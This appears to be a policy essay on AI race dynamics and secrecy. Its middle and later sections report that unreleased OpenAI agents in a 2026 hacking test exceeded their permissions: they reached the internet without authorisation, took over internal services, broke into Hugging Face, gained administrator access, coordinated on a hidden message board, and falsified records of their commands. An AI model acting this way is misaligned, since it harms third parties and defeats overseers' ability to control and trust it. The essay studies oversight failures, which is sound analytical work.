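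The result depends heavily on how bad it would be to win the race alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that its rival would too. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival was holding back. Leaders who think they could control superintelligence and survive any attack would put the value much higher than Katzke and Futerman do. Restraint therefore becomes easy only when governments both agree about the dangers and can see each other's projects.

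A country that builds powerful AI might also try to convince others that it would not misuse it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States could show that it would not use such AI to threaten another nation's survival. For example, the United States could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or take steps that would make attacking its rivals very difficult.

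A rival might not believe American promises. The penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but could seem trivial next to what a country could gain with overwhelming power. The leaders who made the promise might also lose office or change their minds. Even if the promise were public, American voters might not punish a president for breaking it, because it was made to a foreign adversary.

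The promises would not have to be perfect, since rivals would also be unsure about several other things. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI could provide overwhelming power, a 40% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then threaten the rival's survival. The overall chance of such a threat is 10%. If reassurance reduced the last figure to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 4%, which might be too low to justify risking a nuclear war. Patell and Guest observe that experts disagree sharply about how likely a preventive attack is.

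Complete secrecy would make this kind of reassurance nearly impossible, because a government cannot promise to restrain a system it denies having. A company's secrets could cause the same difficulty. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as evidence of American state power. A foreign government might likewise see a company's hidden model as a national weapon, even if US officials did not know about it.

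### Evidence from war games

No country has openly gone to war over an AI project, so researchers have turned to war games, in which people play governments or companies in an invented crisis. Katzke and Futerman cite Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build transformative AI, in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes the game and draws its conclusions from the experience of people who ran it 43 times over four years. Players also made international agreements in some games, though these were often fragile.

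The game is useful for finding ways a crisis could develop, but it does not show how likely war is. The organisers' rules determined how quickly AI improved and what it could do. The players knew the game was about dangerous AI, and they did not face the real consequences of bad decisions. The findings also rest mainly on what facilitators noticed, without a controlled comparison between games where players could see each other's projects and games where they could not.

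*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes an earlier war game that comes closer to testing the effect of a secret advantage. The game had 580 players, and the researchers varied whether a team had a secret way into its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. The secret advantage created the greater danger, because teams that had it trusted it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Fear of being vulnerable did not push players into using nuclear weapons first.

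In the first example with A and B, A knows that its chance of winning is exactly 80%. The players' behaviour suggests that a real government with a hidden AI system might overrate the system and then demand more than its true strength justified. Disclosure might correct this mistake as well as the rival's, because outside experts could challenge the government's estimate.

Military planners may not be able to study the problem much better in private. According to Green and Long, many participants even in classified war games are not cleared to know about the most secret programmes. One American who works on such games said that the secret capabilities appear as "magic pixie dust", which players must trust to work.

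## Whether rivals race more dangerously when they can see each other

A race to build powerful AI could end in disaster even without a war, because a developer that fears losing may cause an accident by skipping safety tests or deploying a system it doesn't understand. Bostrom's worry that openness about capabilities makes such a race more dangerous comes from a small mathematical model he helped write. Later models that changed only a few assumptions reached the opposite result.

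### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

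Enmity, written *e*, is the harm a team sees in a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, because giving up all precautions gains a team only one point.

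The paper compares what happens when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, know only their own, or know everyone's. A company can know its staff and budget but still not know its own capability, because it doesn't know how hard the problem is. In each case, the paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

The case in which everyone knows everything is simple to work out for two teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the laggard has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard is indifferent when

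*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

Being more careful than this would let the laggard overtake the leader, and being less careful would add risk without any benefit. The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which matches the paper's formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With enmity of 1, its safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

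Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety, so two such teams each have an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and a win is worth *se* more to it than a loss. But it loses *ε*/2 because its AI is more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). The table gives the results for two teams, with safety again limited to 1.

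| What teams know | Safety of the winner | Risk of disaster if *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | Risk if *e* = 1, *μ* = 10 | Risk if *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *μ*/(2*e*) | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | *c*/(1 + *e*) | 33% | 1.3% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 42% | 9.7% | 67% |

### Why knowing more can be worse

A team that doesn't know its own capability has little reason to cut corners, because it may be strong enough to win without doing so. It has much more reason to once it learns that it is weak. But if teams know only their own capability, the winner takes a large risk only when both teams are weak, which is rare if *μ* is large.

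If teams know everyone's capability, even two very strong teams will take large risks when they are close in capability. Such close races are more common than races between two weak teams, which is why the risk at *μ* = 10 is about seven times higher when capabilities are public than when they are private.

The last column of the table shows an exception. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues point this out, although in their conclusion they write more simply that information increases the risk.

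Extra competitors also raise the risk when capabilities are public, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, used a different model and found that consolidating the industry can be beneficial.

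### When luck matters

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but added luck. Their competitors are two states, and a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *d* is 0.2, the state with the higher score wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 98% of the time when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

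Luck matters most in a close race. Suppose two equally capable states have chosen the same safety, and one then lowers its own by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 88% if *m* is 20, but only to 55% if *m* is 2. The paper's formulas imply that two states that know they are equal will each choose a safety of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. If enmity (*e*) is 0.9, they choose 0.11 when *m* is 20 and full safety when *m* is 2. In the original model they would take no precautions.

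Learning about rivals therefore leads states to compete less if they are far apart and to cut corners if they are close. Luck weakens the second effect. In the paper's main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. The two papers differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that even the smallest lead was decisive. In both papers, a race is at least as safe when competitors know nothing as when each knows only its own capability.

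Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as researchers learn what a technology requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range, and American spending rose sharply. The Manhattan Project later went ahead with its first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This is weak evidence of recklessness, because the scientists had calculated that this was very unlikely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly suggests that certainty about what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident frontrunner to race.

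The space race better shows what happens when states learn that they are close competitors. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans hurried. A launch in December failed, and they put their first satellite into orbit the following January.

The effect of a wide gap between rivals depends partly on how hostile they are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of this work, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. Telling a bitter rival that it is far behind could therefore make it desperate.

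### Slowing down when rivals can check

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the other's choice. Real developers can watch one another over time and slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

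*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when companies would slow down without being forced to. In its model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the company with the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Each company can promise to keep pace with safety research as long as its rival does, and to race if the rival gets ahead of it. Secrecy weakens this threat, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices.

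Suppose racing at full speed increases a company's profits at a rate of 100% a year, and a racing rival reduces them at a rate of 80%. Both companies discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing company. If disaster strikes at a rate of 15% a year whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the paper's formulas imply that both companies can slow to the pace of safety research only if they can hide new models for no more than about seven months. If the disaster rate is 30%, the limit is two and a half years. If it is below 10%, the companies race even if they can hide nothing, and if it is 50% or more, they can hold back no matter how long they can hide their models.

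These inputs are invented, but Kokotajlo estimates that companies have a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it, a range that includes the seven-month limit. A promise to reveal internal progress could therefore determine whether companies race or hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, of the kind Anthropic has begun to use, could make such a promise believable. They assume that an AI model cannot cause a disaster before its release, so their analysis leaves out that danger of secrecy.

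Faster news about rivals does not always make a race safer. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes two companies that can stop permanently but learn only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may race until a disaster occurs, since a company that stops alone falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is fairly short, each company may still prefer to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

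In one of the paper's examples, each company believes its rival has only about an 8% chance of ever being willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, on average, the companies can agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each is too tempted to wait for confirmation, and both race. Below 0.6 periods, a company can stop first because a willing rival will soon follow. A small increase in transparency could therefore make matters worse, even if a large one would help.

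### Experiments

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which paid more and moved them one and a half steps. The player who got furthest won a large prize, but a winner who had often chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The maximum chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

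The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Looking through the data afterwards, they found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. When the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next by 80–90%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker.

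These results suggest that seeing a rival cut corners can lead people to do the same. They don't show that hiding the rival's choices would have made people act more safely, because the players in every pair could see each other's progress and previous choices. Players who could see neither might have assumed that their rivals were cutting corners.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and found no common strategy. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and rewording the description of the game could change their choices. The models are therefore poor substitutes for human players, let alone for AI companies.

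### Which assumptions fit today's developers

AI companies can't return to knowing nothing, because they test their own models and can buy access to their rivals' released ones. Secrecy therefore hides mainly the most recent months of progress. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while only 20% expected a public release. But participants also mentioned leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting, which can help rivals follow even recent progress.

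Better information may do little harm when developers already assume that a rival is close behind. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader thinks its lead is 0.05. In the original model with public capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1. If it learns that its lead is 0.2, it can raise safety to 0.4. If Kokotajlo is right that rivals already race about as hard as they can, learning that a lead is larger than expected is more likely to change their behavior than learning that it is smaller. However, companies have held back some models because of the risks, so they could still drop precautions if they learned that a rival was closer than they thought.

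The decisiveness of the race is harder to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a refined version of an existing one, which describes much of recent AI progress. But a company whose model comes out a month after a rival's can still sell it, so today's race does not have a single winner. Recursive self-improvement could change this if it turned a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one.

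A race between companies that cannot cooperate would then become more dangerous if they could see that they were close. That is also when Kokotajlo most wants disclosure. His case is stronger if the companies can use what they learn to slow down together, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. To do that, they would need to see how fast their rivals are moving, and preferably what precautions they are taking, as well as what their latest models can do.

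### The missile gap

Secrecy can also make a country race to catch up with a rival that is not ahead. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief, boasting in October 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles by 1959.

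The United States responded by building its own missiles quickly. When it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Khrushchev had hoped that the Americans would accept Soviet demands, but his boasts helped start a race in which his own country was behind.

The false estimates cannot explain the whole build-up, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned the truth. The case is also better evidence that false beliefs increase spending than that they reduce safety. And it doesn't fit the paper's private-information model very well, since the states in that model know the true range of their rivals' capabilities and cannot bluff.

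The earlier race model can show how a mistaken belief might affect safety. When capabilities are public, the laggard's safety is 1 − *e* times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and one team leads by 0.3. If the team knows it is ahead, it chooses a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If it wrongly believes it is behind by 0.3, it chooses a safety of 0.3. It still wins, but the chance of disaster is 70%.

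Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb in a 1939 letter. He later regretted it, saying he would have done nothing for the bomb "had I known that the Germans would not succeed". AI companies could make the same mistake if they hear exaggerated rumours about a rival's unreleased model, and the rival may be happy to let investors believe them. Another announcement would do little to correct such a belief. When the Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force, the Soviet Union would have had to let them count its missiles to correct them. It had only four, so it had little reason to allow a count.

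## What happens to oversight when only a few people know

Kokotajlo's main objection to secret AI projects was that their few members would miss dangers a larger group would catch. Defenders of confidential notification reply that a small group can provide effective oversight if it has the right members and enough authority. Two cases from 2026 help to test these views. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own model was responsible. In August, the US government finished rules for reviewing unreleased models and showed the rules to AI companies but not to the public.

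### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had told law enforcement and analysed a log of more than 17,000 events, but did not know which model had powered the agents. It suggested that the attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a model that anyone can download. It did not mention the possibility that a developer was privately testing the model.

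On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had reached outside systems during an internal test of their hacking abilities, while looking for the answers. OpenAI named one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described another only as "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had hinted that more than two models might have taken part.

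In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI confirmed that there had been two models. It attributed most of the activity to the prototype, an "internal-only research model" that only a few of its staff had used. The public also learned of another unreleased model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that this model had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

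| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | Security staff had traced an alert to the hacking test | Nothing |
| 5–6 July | Security staff had found that agents had taken control of an internal service | The maker of the service's software knew of a flaw in it |
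| 13 July | Nobody had connected the test with Hugging Face | Hugging Face had found an intruder |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI knew about the intrusion, but only as a Hugging Face customer | The public knew that an unidentified model was involved |
| 20 July | OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its own models | Hugging Face knew this too |
| 21 July | OpenAI was still investigating | The public knew that OpenAI's models were responsible |

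### How OpenAI missed the connection

Somebody at OpenAI saw each of the early warning signs, but the people who could have acted on them had only part of the information. After the alert in June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In July, security staff repaired the service that agents had taken over, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

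On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the intruder had affected any of its data. It made the connection only because of an alert two days later about different activity, on its own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found some of Hugging Face's credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. By then nine days had passed since the break-in began, and four since Hugging Face announced it.

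Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI knew the answer earlier and hid it, since it told the public within a day of making the connection. But secrecy about the model probably slowed Hugging Face's investigators, who could not suspect a model they had never heard of and did not know that OpenAI was running hacking tests that week. The OpenAI server's name may have looked innocent because OpenAI was a customer.

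An earlier warning could have given Hugging Face's investigators an obvious company to call after the July break-in. On 26 May, during separate work, OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the break-in, and it is not clear whether anyone at the company noticed it at the time.

The public learned about the events of May and June only in August, after OpenAI had investigated the break-in. OpenAI had told the software's maker about one flaw, but it had not announced that its agents were getting round its controls. In July, a victim had already gone public and held evidence pointing to OpenAI, so the company might not have been able to keep its role secret for long. It faced no such pressure in May and June, which matters for judging how far to rely on voluntary disclosure. California's law on frontier AI did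 not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

The later review found more cases that outsiders had not known about. OpenAI's models had entered four accounts on other companies' services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI said it would notify the owners directly. None of these cases was as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face, but people outside the companies involved might never have heard of them if a victim had not made its own discovery public.

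### Whether more people would have helped

Kokotajlo's argument is partly about how many people look for problems. At OpenAI, what happened after someone noticed a problem was at least as important. Suppose 20 people each have a 10% chance of noticing a dangerous sign. The chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

If someone who notices has only a one-in-four chance of getting the test stopped, each person has a 2.5% chance of both noticing and stopping it. The chance that anyone does so is then

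1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%.

Tripling the number of people to 60 would raise the chance that someone gets the test stopped to 78%. Keeping the group at 20 but tripling each person's chance of getting the test stopped would raise it to 79%. These numbers are invented and assume that people act independently. Colleagues often share the same blind spots, so outsiders could add more than the same number of extra employees. But outsiders could help only if the company let them see the signs and someone was required to respond to their warnings.

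OpenAI's own remedy relies mainly on better monitoring and clearer rules. It already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the software with hindsight. The company has also clarified who can stop a test. In the most severe cases, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

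If these measures work, a small group could have prevented the break-in without telling anyone else. But the public would not know whether the measures work unless OpenAI kept reporting the results. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded instead that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models openly, so Delangue also has a commercial reason to favour openness. Still, his argument has some support, because Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion before OpenAI did.

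### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited three outsiders, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to study what its agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms and results. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August, interviewed nine researchers in some depth, and examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

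During the first visit, which lasted two days, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of what agents had written and done, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check how much was still missing, the investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen agent messages to transcripts. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. The extra material led them to expand and revise their report significantly, so the public would have received a poorer account if the inspection had ended after two days.

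This was far more access than METR's evaluators had in their earlier assessment of several companies, and the investigators praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming. But the investigators could not answer some of the most important questions about oversight, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only seven questions about what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. It left out the warning signs in May, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's safeguards and response, and whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

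Only OpenAI has explained why its staff missed the signs. The investigators did not see the company's report before it was published and did not check its claims. OpenAI admitted several embarrassing mistakes, which makes its account more believable, but a company investigating itself can choose which mistakes to discuss. An outside investigator with access to the staff's messages from May and June could have checked who knew what.

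The investigators could not run the main model either. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could study only what the model had already done, and could not test whether it would do something worse in a different situation.

In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators also found that agents had falsified the record of what a command had done. All the examples they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Much of this work used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

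Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It allowed only thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement helps readers judge an edited report, but they still have to trust the investigators.

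Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they admit this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. Anyone who needs a company's permission to investigate will feel similar pressure, though an investigator with a legal right of access would feel less.

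### The government's unpublished rules

While OpenAI ran these tests, the US government was working on its own system for overseeing unreleased models. President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that created a classified test of models' hacking abilities and called for a voluntary review framework within 60 days. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the director of the NSA would consult other officials and decide which models were powerful enough for the framework to cover. A developer would give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before anyone else. Selected "trusted partners" could also use it before the general public.

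The White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would harm free speech and innovation. PBS quoted Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order was vague about how models would be chosen.

The government was controlling who could use some models before it finished the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, and Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), this was the first time the government had used its power over exports to control access to an AI model. At first, only trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and the government did not publish their names. On 30 June the department lifted all the restrictions.

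OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to some customers before others. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works to prevent authoritarian government in the United States, believes that OpenAI privately agreed with the government in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. Early access can give security firms and important industries time to repair their systems before criminals have the same tools. But a bank or software company that gets a much better model several weeks before its competitors can also use it to gain a commercial advantage, and the competitors may not know that anyone has early access.

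On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. The order had made the test and threshold for covered models secret, but not the framework itself. The official said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

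Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. They asked to be free to keep comparing different versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Governments often consult the companies they plan to regulate, and these companies may have had good technical reasons for their request. But competitors and critics had no chance to argue against it, as they would have had if the draft had been published.

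Some of the framework's contents leaked the day after the announcement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered models whose developers do not release their weights, if the models were "state-of-the-art" and posed national security risks. The framework did not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model, store it securely and keep detailed logs of who used it. Companies that the White House had not invited to its meeting still did not know what the rules were.

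Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. If the framework works that way, it would probably have missed the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release that model and the 30 days before release would never have begun. The officials reviewing GPT-5.6 could have known a lot about it without learning that OpenAI was testing a more dangerous model at the same time.

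### The lawsuit and the 30 withheld records

Protect Democracy asked four government offices for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to request federal records. It sued them on 1 September. Later that month it narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal basis for the system, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a related programme in which government and industry share information about security flaws. It did not ask for the classified test or the threshold for covered models.

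On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

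| Records | Pages | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal advice |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | The privacy of internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

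The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This claim is most plausible for the messages about partners. A foreign spy who knew which organisations had early access to a powerful model might find one of them easier to break into than the developer. A published list would also reveal some of the developers' customers. The government could reduce these risks by publishing the criteria for choosing partners, their number and their industries, but not their names.

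The argument is weaker for the framework itself, because it is hard to see how an adversary would benefit from reading the ordinary procedures for submitting a model. The government could black out any sentences that would help someone evade the review, but it said that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. The national security exemption also applies only to properly classified information, and in August the White House official had referred to the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it later, possibly for a good reason.

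The first message about trusted partners in the list of records is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists it received. This suggests that being a customer of an AI company may be the usual way to become a partner, which could leave out smaller firms and independent researchers. The only record the government identified as covering the system's legal basis is a draft written before the President signed the final order.

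Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents available in early November. A judge may still order the government to release some of the records. By then, as Protect Democracy points out, companies may have released several more generations of models under the same rules.

### Favouritism and mistakes

Protect Democracy argues that secret rules prevent the usual checks on government from working. Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and courts cannot review decisions they do not know about. An excluded company cannot challenge the decision without knowing the reason for it. The public cannot tell whether officials chose the partners for security reasons or because of the partners' influence.

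Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the administration has made companies compete for favourable treatment and has retaliated against AI companies that limited how the government could use their technology. Officials with that record could use a secret review to delay one company's model and approve a rival's. The public evidence does not show that they have done so, but the government has withheld all the messages about partners, which would be the best evidence.

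Outsiders cannot easily tell when officials make mistakes either. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Officials may have acted too quickly and then realised that the danger was smaller than they had thought, or Anthropic may have fixed a real problem in the meantime. VandeHei's report that the administration rejected or pulled back several models suggests that officials do not approve everything companies send them, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped the right models.

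Secret rules can also cause mistakes by preventing experts from sharing information. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and the outside investigators published detailed reports within about six weeks, and researchers at other companies could use them to look for similar behaviour in their own models. Protect Democracy notes that these researchers do not know whether the government's review checks for this behaviour. They therefore cannot point out a missing test or avoid repeating one that the government already runs.

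Officials could have published the seven pages of procedure after finishing them without slowing a review, and they could still have kept the test secret. The rules may be good, and a defender of the system could argue that officials need to move faster than a public process would allow and that experienced NSA staff may understand the dangers better than most outside critics. Neither argument requires keeping the finished rules secret. The secrecy also did little to keep the contents from people with good contacts. Several companies had seen the rules, and a reporter learned the main points within a day. The public still cannot read the whole document, but a foreign government with spies inside an AI company probably could.

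At OpenAI, the people with the facts failed to combine them, and the company later explained much of what went wrong. This is evidence that a small group can make a serious mistake even when it has no wish to hide anything. In the government's case, nobody outside the group knows how well it has performed, which shows how secrecy about rules can prevent people from finding out whether there has been a mistake. Neither case includes a similar company or agency that told more people, so we can't tell from them how much better a larger group would have done.

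### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The promised safeguards are internal safety teams, outside auditors and board committees. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

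None of these commitments, as the White House has announced them, requires a company to tell the public or the government that an unreleased model exists. Safety teams and board committees answer to the company. An auditor might come across a hidden model, but a confidentiality agreement could prevent them from disclosing it. The January standards could add a duty to report such models, though companies would still follow them voluntarily.

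OpenAI already had an internal safety group and a board committee on safety and security when its models broke into Hugging Face, but neither prevented the break-in. Board members can act only on what staff tell them, and here the warnings had not even reached all the right people in the security team's leadership. A new committee would be more useful if staff had to report certain events to it automatically, such as any model reaching the internet without permission.

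Auditors could add more, because they do not depend on the company's managers to notice a problem. How much they add will depend on details that the companies and the government have not yet settled. The investigators at OpenAI needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of records, and they could not examine the company's own response. An auditor who can choose the dates and questions would learn more about why a safeguard failed. But a company that hires and pays its auditor can also replace it, so the auditor has a stronger reason to be lenient than Wijk and his colleagues had.

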